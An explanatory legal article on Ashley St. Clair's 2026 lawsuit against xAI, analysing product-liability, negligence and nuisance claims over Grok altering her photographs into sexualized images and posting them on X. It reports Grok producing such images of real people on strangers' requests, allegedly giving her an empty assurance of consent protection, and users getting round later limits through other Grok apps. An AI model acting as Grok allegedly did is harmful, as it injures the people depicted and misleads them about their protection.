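# Product-liability, nuisance and negligence claims in Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI

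## The lawsuit and what it alleges

On 15 January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, an American political commentator, sued xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in a New York state court. She alleges that Grok, the company's chatbot, altered real photographs of her into sexualized images at the request of strangers and posted the results on X, the social network xAI owns. Such images are called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images of real people made or altered with AI without their consent.

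Her suit, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp.*, rests mainly on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which a court can award damages or issue an order. Courts developed the torts she relies on to deal with dangerous machines, careless conduct and blocked roads, long before software could produce a picture on request. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* points out that there is still little precedent for using them against the makers of such software. The facts on which the case depends are allegations from St. Clair's complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and she has not yet proved any of them.

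### The parties

St. Clair was 27 when she sued. She describes herself as a writer and political strategist and has one million followers on X, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex, is taking*, describes her as a conservative influencer who left college in her early twenties to promote right-wing causes. She and Musk have a son, born in 2024, and Musk wrote on X the week she filed that he would seek full custody. The custody dispute is separate from the lawsuit, but it affects the public argument. Nolan reports that commenters on X regularly accuse her of pursuing Musk's money.

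St. Clair's lawyer is Carrie Goldberg, who founded the New York firm C.A. Goldberg in 2014. The firm works on sexual privacy, victims' rights and suits against technology companies, and lists Amazon, Grindr and Snap among the companies it has taken on. The Verge's *Ashley st clair elon musk grok undressing lawsuit* (2026) places Goldberg at the forefront of lawyers who treat harmful online services as defective products. Claims about how a company designed its product are an attempt to avoid Section 230, a 1996 US law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. Many suits over what users post have failed because of it.

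The defendant in St. Clair's case is X.AI Holdings Corp., which was the parent company of the xAI group when she filed. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its chatbot, Grok, answers typed requests with text or pictures. X is the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022 and xAI took over in March 2025. xAI joined SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, but the court papers use the earlier name.

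Baldocchi notes that people harmed by deepfakes have usually had to sue the individuals responsible, because courts have tended to protect the platforms. But St. Clair alleges that a single group of companies built the software that made the images, controlled the account that posted them and ran the network where people saw them.

### How Grok edited photographs on X

Grok has its own account on X, which users can tag as they would tag a person. To have a photograph altered, a user replied publicly to a post containing it, tagged Grok, and described the change in ordinary words. Grok then generated an altered version and posted it as a reply in the same thread, where anyone reading the thread could see it. The person in the photograph was not involved and might learn of the altered picture only by coming across it.

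Deepfake tools had been widely available since 2017, but most of them gave the user a file and left the user to decide whether to publish it. On X, a single request produced the image and made the company's own account publish it. Baldocchi considers Grok's images especially harmful for this reason, given the size of the audience.

The practice spread quickly in late December 2025, when X users could have photographs edited this way for free. Copyleaks, an analysis company cited by Baldocchi, believes it began when adult performers asked Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves, and that other users then saw that the same method worked on people who had not consented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January.

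The restrictions came in stages. Open Class Actions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI Alleges Elon Musk's Grok Published Millions of* reports that a California class action alleges xAI put the function behind a paid subscription on 8 January. On 14 January, the day before St. Clair sued, X announced that only paid accounts could create and edit images, and that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing where that is illegal. People Daily's *Elon Musk's baby mama sues over explicit images generated by Grok* quotes a promise to "geoblock" such images, or block them by country, but the promise covered only requests made through the Grok account or Grok inside X, and Grok also had its own website and app. The European research group AI Forensics found users getting round the limits through the website and through Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video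 tool. St. Clair told Nolan in late January that people were still producing images of her outside X.

How much a rule tied to local illegality helps someone living in New York also depends on which places the company treats as covered. The California plaintiffs allege that the country limits did not apply across the United States.

### The events in the complaint

St. Clair says altered images of her began appearing on X in 2025. The complaint describes images of her as an adult in sexualized poses and, in at least one case, in swimwear marked with swastikas; St. Clair is Jewish. It also alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her at 14, in which she was fully dressed, to show her in swimwear. Delouya and Gold's *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* reports the allegation that users searched for photographs of her at that age and then asked Grok to undress her.

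Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she publicly told Grok she did not consent, and privately reported the images to X and asked the company to remove them. She says X first answered that the images broke none of its policies, then later assured her that her images would "not be used or altered without explicit consent" in future.

Accounts differ on who gave that assurance. Newsday attributes it to the platform, while TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* and Baldocchi attribute it to Grok. The difference could matter because a staff member who gives such an assurance can presumably act on it, for instance by adding a name to a list of people whose pictures the software must leave alone, whereas a chatbot can generate one with no mechanism behind it. St. Clair can use either version.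 If xAI was able to block images of her, it allegedly failed to do so after she asked; if it was not, its product gave her a false assurance about her safety. In both cases, she can argue that the company had notice of the problem before the later images appeared.

Her main grievance is about the later images. The complaint alleges that Grok generated "countless" sexual and degrading images of her in January 2026, and St. Clair told Nolan that speaking out brought more of them. Some used pictures from her own profile, and she said her small child's backpack was visible in the background of one. She describes humiliation, mental distress and fear of the people who look at the images.

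Finally, St. Clair alleges that X retaliated against her for complaining. The complaint says X removed her premium subscription and verification mark and stopped her from earning money from her posts, including the share of advertising revenue that came with verified status. The account's records should make it easy to establish that she lost the subscription and payments. Motive may be harder to prove, because she would have to show that X acted because of her complaints and not for an ordinary policy reason. Retaliation is not among the reported counts, so the episode is likely to serve as evidence for other claims, especially those that depend on what the company knew and intended.

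### How xAI and Musk answered

xAI has said very little in public about her account of events. When the Associated Press asked about the lawsuit, the company replied with three words, "Legacy Media Lies", which do not identify any allegation as false. Its fullest early response was a suit of its own, filed in Texas on the same day, and the passages that TheWrap quotes from it concern where St. Clair was entitled to sue.

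Musk had addressed the wider controversy a day earlier in a post that Delouya and Gold quote. He denied knowing of any naked pictures of minors made by Grok, writing "Literally zero." He also wrote that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, because its operating principle was to obey the law of each country or state. Neither statement directly addresses St. Clair's allegations. The image made from her photograph at 14 allegedly showed her in swimwear, so both the denial and the allegation could be true. Under product-liability law, the test is whether a product was reasonably safe, and a product can fail it without violating any criminal statute.

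Musk came closer to a defence in another post that month, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that xAI later put a screenshot of that post at the start of a complaint against one of its users. This position treats Grok as a tool and the person who types the request as the wrongdoer. St. Clair's complaint, quoted by The Verge, takes the opposite view: "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation."

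In its 14 January announcement, X also declared zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity and child sexual exploitation. St. Clair's lawyers may cite the new limits as a sign that safer settings were available all along. St. Clair made a similar point on television when she called safety measures added after the harm "damage control". A court might not let a jury hear the argument in that form, because American rules of evidence generally bar using later repairs to prove that a product was defective. The rules allow such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it.

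### The counts and the relief

Each count in a complaint states a separate legal ground for holding the defendant liable. The same facts can support several counts, and a plaintiff who loses on one may still win on another. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists nine counts in St. Clair's case. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026), a summary from the day of filing, names five of them and adds "among others".

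| Count | What it asserts, in brief | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | A flaw in the plan of the product, present in every copy, makes it unreasonably dangerous | National Law Review, MLex, The Verge |
| Manufacturing defect (strict liability) | The product departed from its own design | National Law Review, MLex |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | The maker gave inadequate warning of a danger | National Law Review; MLex, as "marketing defect" |
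| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, where it had a duty to take it, and so caused harm | National Law Review, MLex |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct, deliberate or reckless, caused severe distress | National Law Review; Newsday, as "infliction of emotional distress" |
| Public nuisance | The company substantially interfered with a right held by the public at large | National Law Review, The Verge |
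| Unjust enrichment | The company profited at her expense | National Law Review, MLex |
| Deceptive business practices | The company misled consumers, contrary to state statute | National Law Review |
| Violation of statutory privacy rights | The company infringed privacy rights that a statute grants | National Law Review |

Seven of the nine therefore have at least two sources. Only the law firm's list includes the deceptive-practices count and gives the exact form of the privacy count, although Delouya and Gold report that St. Clair claims a loss of privacy. Her lawyers had filed an amended complaint by 23 January, and the law firm's article, published on 17 February, does not specify whether it describes the original or the amended version. MLex's five counts are from the original.

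The first three counts rely on strict liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. This helps a plaintiff, who can focus on the product rather than the company's internal conduct. These counts can succeed only if Grok is legally a product. The negligence, emotional distress and nuisance claims don't have that requirement, so a ruling that Grok is a service would weaken the case but not end it.

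To prove unjust enrichment in New York, a plaintiff must show that the defendant gained at her expense and that it would be unfair to let the defendant keep the gain. New York courts regularly dismiss the claim when it merely repeats a tort claim based on the same facts, so it is unlikely to determine the outcome of this case.

St. Clair's complaint does not identify the people who typed the requests, and she is not suing them, according to National Law Review. Anonymous users are hard to trace and often have little money, and a judgment against one of them would not change how Grok works. Leaving them out is still a risk, because xAI can tell a jury that the people really responsible have not been sued.

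St. Clair asks for a jury trial and an undisclosed amount in damages. She also asks for court orders to stop xAI from allowing further deepfakes of her, starting with a restraining order, which can take effect within days.

### From complaint to trial

After the complaint, the defendant in a civil case can file an answer, which admits or denies each allegation, or first make a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end a claim because it would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. At this stage the judge hears no witnesses, assumes the alleged facts are true, and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim. The judge decides questions of law independently. For example, if St. Clair alleges that Grok posted an image after she had objected, the judge assumes that it did, but need not accept an allegation that Grok is a "product", because that is a legal conclusion.

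A motion of this kind can remove some claims and leave others in place. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager's suicide after his conversations with a chatbot, involved a similar mix of claims, including strict liability, negligence, emotional distress, unjust enrichment and deceptive practices. According to National Law Review, the federal court denied the company's motion in part in 2025, and the case continued with fewer claims.

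Claims that survive proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. This could be the most valuable stage for St. Clair because much of what she alleges concerns records that only xAI holds: users' requests, the pictures Grok returned, the handling of her reports, the reasons for the changes to her account, and any testing of safeguards before the editing function opened to the public. xAI could also use discovery to test her claims, including the extent of her distress and lost income.

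Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Any remaining claims go to a jury. St. Clair would have to persuade the jury that her account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Most civil cases settle or otherwise end before that point. The request for an urgent order is handled more quickly, and a judge can rule on it while the rest of the case is pending.

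There is no reported ruling on whether any of St. Clair's nine counts states a valid claim. xAI moved the case from state court to federal court in Manhattan on the day she filed it. Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) lists it there as No. 1:26-cv-00386, a personal injury case before Judge Andrew L. Carter Jr. A federal judge in New York then asked for an explanation of the requests for an injunction and a change of court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*. The later filings that Law360 reports are in xAI's Texas suit against St. Clair. She asked the Texas court to dismiss that suit in April 2026, and xAI urged the court in August to let it proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Both filings concern which court should hear the dispute.

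## Whether Grok is a product in law

St. Clair's three strict-liability claims depend on Grok being a product, a restriction that comes from the doctrine's history. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a California case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor proposed strict liability for the makers of defective goods. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Traynor reasoned that manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot and can insure against a cost that might ruin an injured customer.

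This reasoning suits a factory that makes thousands of identical bottles better than it suits a doctor or an architect, whose jobs each differ and who are generally liable only if they fail to take reasonable care. Courts have also been reluctant to apply strict liability to ideas, since an author who had to guarantee every sentence might not publish. Grok is hard to classify because it is mass-market software that does a separate job for each user and produces a picture.

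### The definition of a product

American courts usually start from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its current version defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if people distribute and use them much like tangible goods. Software is not tangible in the ordinary sense, so a plaintiff usually has to argue that its distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods.

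New York's leading decision on what counts as a product concerns coke ovens, the large ovens that turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. In *Matter of Eighth Jud. Dist. Asbestos Litig* (2019), usually called *Terwilliger*, a dead worker's estate blamed his cancer on fumes from the ovens. A lower appeals court had ruled that the ovens were not products, but the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that ruling. According to an extract in the New York Appellate Digest (2019), the Court of Appeals treated the assembly of the ovens on the customer's site as a matter of logistics and found that the manufacturer was best placed to assess their safety.

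The court tied whether something is a product to whether its manufacturer should have a duty to warn, and avoided a fixed definition. That duty depends on the manufacturer's control over the design, how standardized the item is, and the manufacturer's superior knowledge of the dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse. The judge, not the jury, decides whether something is a product.

St. Clair has good arguments under this test. xAI controls Grok's design, offered the same editing function to a mass audience, and could find out how people were using it far more easily than she could.

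### Books, games and information

xAI has more help from a line of cases about publications. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what they could safely eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the publisher was not strictly liable. It distinguished the physical book, which could have a defect like any other object, from the ideas and information in it. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as they use a compass, and suggested that software which fails to do what its maker designed it to do might be one too.

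Other courts made the same distinction for entertainment. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* collects several examples, including claims over Dungeons & Dragons books, a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing, and films and websites that allegedly led a student to kill. In each case, the court rejected strict liability because the complaint was really about ideas. The Florida court said that courts do not generally treat ideas, images, information or words as products.

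The word "images" poses a problem for St. Clair, but her injury came about differently from those in the older cases, where someone absorbed an idea and then acted on it. No one had to believe or imitate the pictures of her for them to cause harm. A user gave an instruction, and the software allegedly carried it out and published the result. In that respect Grok is closer to the chart or the compass than to the mushroom book, although what hurt her was still a picture.

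### Judging software one feature at a time

Social media cases gave courts a way to assess a platform's functions separately instead of deciding whether the whole platform is a product. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took this approach in November 2023, in federal lawsuits over young people's alleged addiction to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. For each alleged defect, she asked whether the function resembled something tangible or was closer to ideas and expression. Missing parental controls, for example, could be compared to a missing child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle.

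New York Attorney General Letitia James made similar comparisons in a brief to the Court of Appeals (New York State Attorney General, 2026). She argued that autoplay and endless scrolling resemble a slot machine, that notifications resemble a pager, and that televisions, radios and Kindles are products even though they deliver speech. The social media companies had argued that their platforms are not standardized because every user sees a different mix of content. James answered that the features are the same for everyone, even if the content varies.

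Some courts have been less receptive. The Florida order cites a California ruling that Facebook was more like a service than a product when the plaintiff complained that it had connected people who went on to commit a murder. Another California court, hearing the state counterpart of the addiction litigation, found that using a social network differs from buying an ordinary product. The outcome can therefore depend on which feature the plaintiff blames.

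Grok's editing function has an obvious tangible counterpart in photo-editing software sold on a disc. The safeguard that St. Clair says was missing also has a physical precedent, since many colour photocopiers detect banknotes and block the copying of them. Nobody would call a photocopier a service because it screens what users copy for one harmful category.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

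*Garcia* is the most useful precedent for St. Clair because it applied this approach to a generative AI chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with artificial characters, since April 2023. Garcia alleged that he became dependent on it within months, withdrew from ordinary life and believed he was in love with one of the characters. The app was free, but he eventually bought the premium version for $9.99 a month.

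Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service. Garcia answered that the app could have some aspects of a service and still be a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway largely agreed with her.

Conway began with the rule that ideas are not products, then looked at cases challenging the design of an app. In one, *Brookes v. Lyft*, a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product because the plaintiff blamed its distracting design and not any idea it expressed. Conway then separated Garcia's allegations about content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not verify ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material.

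Conway found that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Character.AI was therefore a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" and not from ideas or expressions within it.

Almost any harmful output is possible only because somebody designed the software to allow it, so a broad reading of that reasoning would leave little of the rule that ideas are not products. An age check avoids this problem because a company can verify a user's age without examining conversations. St. Clair's proposed safeguards are mostly like a filter for indecent material, which has to examine content. But Conway included the inability to exclude indecent content in the list of design complaints, which gives St. Clair a direct answer to this objection.

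Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether a defect caused Setzer's death, and was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. National Law Review reports that the court refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The court then dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or seek to reopen the litigation. There was no jury trial or appellate review of the product ruling.

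Even before the settlement, law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope". St. Clair can cite *Garcia* as persuasive authority, but it is one federal trial judge's decision applying Florida law, and a New York court is free to disagree with it.

### New York apps and newer AI cases

New York decisions on apps favour St. Clair but do not settle the matter. In June 2025 Justice Paul Goetz, a Manhattan trial judge, let Norma Nazario sue Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over the death of her 15-year-old son, who was riding on top of a subway train. She alleges that their algorithms pushed dangerous videos to him that he had not looked for, according to Product Law Perspective (2025). Her product liability claim went forward along with claims for negligence and wrongful death, as Claims Journal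 (2025) reports, but she still has to prove her case.

The more important case is *Patterson v. Meta*. Survivors and relatives of victims sued after a gunman killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, alleging that addictive social media platforms contributed to his radicalization. A trial judge allowed the product claims but noted that the companies might later show their platforms were not products, according to Manatt's *Communications Decency Act Does Not Bar Claims Against Social Media Companies*.

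The New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed by three votes to two in July 2025 in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The majority only assumed that the platforms were products, because it thought Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the companies anyway. The two dissenters concluded that social media platforms are products under New York law, relying on the *Terwilliger* factors and on the fact that the platforms, once released, are uniform for all users.

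The plaintiffs took the case to the Court of Appeals, where James filed a brief supporting them in July 2026. A decision there could settle the question for New York, though the court could also decide the case on Section 230 alone, as the majority below did. A separate appeal in the state's lawsuit against TikTok raises the same issue, and Bloomberg Government's *NY TikTok Addiction Case Hinges on State's Standing to Sue* identifies the platform's status as a key question. Without guidance from the Court of Appeals, a federal judge applying New York law to Grok would have to predict how that court would rule.

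The 2026 rulings on generative AI do not settle whether such systems are products. In February a California judge ordered the coordination of at least nine lawsuits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but grouping cases for efficiency does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge refused to halt another death case against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling depended on whether parallel state proceedings would resolve all the claims.

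AI companies still dispute that their chatbots are products. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes OpenAI's argument to a Florida federal court that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one". xAI will probably argue much the same about Grok.

### The model, the image tool and the account

"Grok" can mean at least three things, and some fit the definition of a product better than others. One is the underlying model, a trained mathematical system that runs on xAI's computers. Developers can pay for access to xAI's models, but an ordinary X user never receives a copy. The model is easier to see as a component of something else, like an engine in a car. *Garcia* offers some support for this view. Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because its technology allegedly formed part of Character.AI.

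The image tool is the best candidate for a product. xAI designed it, gave it a standard set of functions and offered it to the public for a recognizable use. A complaint about a missing safeguard in the tool also resembles the design complaints that survived in *Garcia*.

The Grok account on X is harder to classify. Nobody buys an account that replies to posts, and its pictures appear among ordinary users' posts. If St. Clair complains about what the account published, xAI can compare the account to a newspaper. Her claim is stronger if she challenges the decision to connect an image generator to a public account with no check before images are posted. A company can change that design without reviewing any particular picture, for example by sending edited images privately to the person who asked for them.

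The lack of payment does not necessarily keep Grok from being a product. Many of the people who edited photographs with Grok paid nothing, and Baldocchi notes that even after the move to paid accounts, the Associated Press found a free account in California that could still produce such images. The Restatement requires commercial distribution, which is broader than a sale and covers companies that give away a product to promote another business. Free image editing could plausibly attract people to X, where xAI earned money from advertising and subscriptions. The *Patterson* dissenters likewise thought that a platform could be a product even though users provide data instead of money.

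A court that follows this approach would probably let the claim proceed as it relates to the image tool and its connection to X. It would have less reason to treat the model or an individual post as a separate product.

### Whether a bystander can sue

St. Clair does not need to have bought Grok or asked it for a picture to bring a strict liability claim. New York's Court of Appeals settled the general point in *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), in which a car with allegedly defective steering crossed the road and hit another vehicle. The court allowed the injured people to recover from the manufacturer under strict liability even though they had no dealings with it. Bystanders arguably need this rule more than customers, who can inspect a product or refuse to use it.

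*Brookes v. Lyft* applied the same idea to software. The plaintiff was not using the Lyft app when a Lyft driver hit him, but the court still treated the app as a product for his claim. A person whose photograph someone else uploads to Grok is in a similar position. xAI could easily have foreseen that people would use an image editor on photographs of others, and St. Clair says she told the company it was happening to her.

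Unlike the Lyft driver, who was allegedly distracted, the users who requested images of St. Clair acted on purpose and wanted the result they got. In *Patterson*, the majority said that the gunman's crimes would break the chain of causation even if the claims were only about addiction. xAI can make a similar argument about its users, but it is weaker here because Grok allegedly produced and posted the harmful images, whereas the gunman carried out the attack himself, away from the platforms. *Terwilliger* also takes foreseeable misuse into account, so a user's bad purpose should not automatically defeat the claim.

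The type of injury St. Clair alleges may be a bigger obstacle to her claims than her status as a bystander. In December 2025, a judge of the Manhattan federal court where xAI moved her case dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings. According to Mondaq, the judge held that New York product liability requires physical injury. The reported harms in St. Clair's complaint are mainly emotional. Judges of that court do not have to follow each other's rulings, but if Judge Carter followed this one, her strict liability claims could fail even if Grok is a product and bystanders can sue.

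### The argument that Grok is a service or a speaker

xAI's best argument that Grok is a service is probably that it never leaves the company's hands. New York's traditional test for a design defect looks at a product's condition when it leaves the seller, but Grok runs on xAI's computers and the company can change it at any time. A user sends in a photograph with an instruction and receives a finished picture, much as a customer might from a photo retoucher. Google made a related argument about its own chatbot in May 2026. According to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), the company argued that outputs which change with each conversation are unsuitable for product liability.

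Grok differs from a human retoucher, who can look at each photograph and refuse the job. It applies the same design to millions of requests, so one bad design decision can injure many people, which is the situation strict liability was meant for. xAI's continuing control over Grok is also a reason to hold it responsible under *Terwilliger*, because xAI can change Grok for everyone at once, while a car manufacturer has to recall vehicles to fix a defect.

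xAI can base the argument that Grok is a speaker on St. Clair's own case. She says that the pictures are xAI's creation. If so, xAI can reply that she is suing over expression, which belongs under defamation or privacy law. A Delaware ruling from July 2026 gives this some support. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false statements by its Bard chatbot. The ruling suggests that a company may have to answer for a chatbot's output much as it does for its own words.

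The software behind the words could still be a product. Starbuck's claim concerned Bard's output, while St. Clair can direct her product claims at how Grok works, including the lack of a reliable way for people to keep their photographs out of the editor. Her lawyers would have to describe the defect carefully, because even James, who supports treating social media platforms as products, distinguished harmful design from a failure to screen particular content. xAI will argue that St. Clair's complaint is about screening.

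xAI has a consistency problem of its own. Musk's public defence treats Grok as a tool. Tools are products, and a manufacturer that relies on that defence will find it harder to tell a judge that it was providing a service or expressing itself.

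## Defects in design, manufacture and warnings

Even if a judge treats Grok as a product, St. Clair still has to show that it was defective. She pleads all three kinds of defect that product law recognizes: a bad design, a mistake in carrying out the design, and a failure to warn. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, called xAI "a not reasonably safe product" in a statement to reporters quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal. The wording is deliberate, because "not reasonably safe" is New York's test for a design defect.

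### New York's test for a design defect

The test comes from *Voss v. Black & Decker Manufacturing Co* (1983), a case about a circular saw. Carlton Voss was cutting boards when the saw hit a knot, jumped about 18 inches and came down on his hand, severing part of his thumb. The blade guard had closed as the manufacturer intended, but it left 53 degrees of the blade exposed, and the safety standard whose logo the saw carried allowed only 45. The jury rejected Voss's negligence claim, and the trial judge did not let it consider strict liability. The Court of Appeals, in an opinion by Judge Jasen, sent the strict-liability claim back for a new trial.

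Under Jasen's rule, jurors imagine a reasonable person who knew about the alleged defect when the manufacturer made the product. The design is defective if that person would conclude that the product's usefulness did not outweigh the risk of selling it in that form. The manufacturer's actual knowledge does not matter. The plaintiff has to show a substantial likelihood of harm, a feasible safer design, and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing the injury. The manufacturer can argue that it had already reduced the risks as far as it could while keeping the product useful at an acceptable cost.

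Jasen listed seven factors that a jury may consider:

1. How useful the product is, both to the public and to the person using it.
2. How likely it is to injure someone.
3. Whether a safer design was available.
4. Whether the manufacturer could have made it safer without ruining how it works or making it too expensive.
5. Whether the plaintiff could have avoided the injury by using the product carefully.
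6. How much the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the danger.
7. Whether the manufacturer could spread the cost of a safer design across its customers.

No factor is decisive, and the judge tells the jury which ones are relevant. Chief Judge Lippman quoted a later version of the list in *Yun Tung Chow v Reckitt & Colman, Inc* (2011). It lists usefulness to the public and usefulness to the user as separate factors and leaves out careful use. That version suits St. Clair slightly better, since she was not using Grok.

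In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), which Baldocchi relies on in discussing St. Clair's claim, the Court of Appeals applied the rule to a post-hole digger. A farmer had thrown away the digger's plastic safety shield after years of contact with the ground destroyed it. A 16-year-old girl was later helping her stepfather use the borrowed machine when it caught her jacket and severed her arm. In an opinion by Judge Abdus-Salaam, the court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million and confirmed that manufacturers must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

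St. Clair's complaint calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to the ABA Journal. "As designed" means the danger comes from the product's design, so she does not need to show a malfunction. To prove the danger was unreasonable, she has to show that Grok was more dangerous than it needed to be, considering what a safer version would have cost and what it would have prevented people from doing. The law does not require saws to have no exposed blade, for example, because they could not cut wood. Under New York's standard jury instruction, quoted in a ruling on FindLaw, jurors weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and cost, and against the risks, usefulness and cost of the alternatives.

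New York courts still use older wording of the rule, which describes a defective product as one in a condition "not reasonably contemplated by the ultimate consumer", as the New York Appellate Division did in *Decaro v Somerset Indus., Inc* (2024). xAI could argue that its product does not fit this description because the users who asked for images of St. Clair got what they expected. But Jasen thought the competing definitions of a defect caused confusion, and he chose reasonable safety as the standard. It would also be strange to judge a product's danger to a victim by what her harasser expected of it.

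### The safeguards that plaintiffs call standard

The most detailed list of possible safeguards comes from a March 2026 complaint against xAI by three Tennessee girls. *Class Action Complaint*, by their lawyers Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues (2026), alleges that developers of image generators normally use several layers of protection. They remove sexual and abusive pictures from the training data, which makes the model less likely to produce them. Before release, they pay outside experts to try to defeat the safeguards, a practice known as red teaming. They also screen users' requests and give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, to avoid sexual content.

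A classifier, software that sorts images into categories, examines each finished picture before anyone sees it. According to the complaint, it should detect sexualized images of real people and withhold them. The complaint also lists watermarks, matching against databases of known abuse images, and removal of reported images within 48 hours.

Rios's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California in January for a South Carolina woman, proposes two further changes that concern X directly. Grok could stop posting sexualized edits publicly and delete its own posts when the person in the image objects. The woman says that she reported an altered picture of herself several times a day and that X did not remove it until the third day.

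All of this is the plaintiffs' account of industry practice, but OpenAI's documents support much of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtered training data, a policy check before a request reaches the image model, and a monitor that reviews both the uploaded picture and the finished one. This version came out after the events in St. Clair's complaint, and the *Voss* test uses the state of the art at the time of manufacture. But the card also states that OpenAI has used image and text classifiers since it launched GPT-4o image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) is dated 25 March 2025, nine months before the surge of images on X.

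Rios cites Google's documentation as evidence that the company filters both training data and prompts. The support for red teaming is less complete. The 2.5 card reports automated tests with hostile prompts, but not attacks by outside experts.

There is also evidence against the plaintiffs' account. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. Martin and colleagues allege that every major company except xAI built image tools that could not make sexually explicit pictures. Those tools could have blocked nudity but still allowed swimwear, which appears in several of the images St. Clair describes. xAI can therefore tell a jury that its competitors' tools did some of the same things. St. Clair can reply that those tools generally gave the picture only to the person who asked for it, while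 Grok posted it publicly.

The Tennessee complaint also goes too far in alleging that xAI used none of the standard safeguards, since it acknowledges elsewhere that Grok had an instruction not to create child sexual abuse material. Rios alleges more narrowly that xAI either had no image classifier or did not use one effectively. St. Clair would do better with the narrower allegation, because xAI could disprove the broader one by showing that it had one working filter.

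Industry standards matter in New York. In a ruling published on Casemine, an appeals court refused to dismiss a claim over an auger because the maker's expert had not shown that the auger met the standards of its time. Voss could point to a specific number of degrees, but much of what the Tennessee complaint cites is general guidance from bodies such as Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and NIST, the US standards agency, that sets no maximum number of harmful images a generator may produce. MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that a May version of the class action over images posted on X still alleges a failure to meet industry standards. An expert will probably have to tell the jury what those standards required in December 2025.

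### "Spicy" mode as evidence of a choice

xAI advertised Grok's permissiveness from the beginning. When it announced the chatbot in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Grok Imagine came out in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode that an employee had said "can do nudity". Martin and colleagues quote an October announcement that presented the mode as a tool for "edgier, more visually daring narratives". They also cite a post in which Musk defended it by comparing it to the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats, apparently a reference to the greater availability of pornography on VHS.

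Rios also cites a published system prompt in which xAI told Grok that, unless instructed otherwise, it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content". It also cites an X post by a senior employee, written less than two weeks before Grok Imagine's launch, saying that the company "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team.

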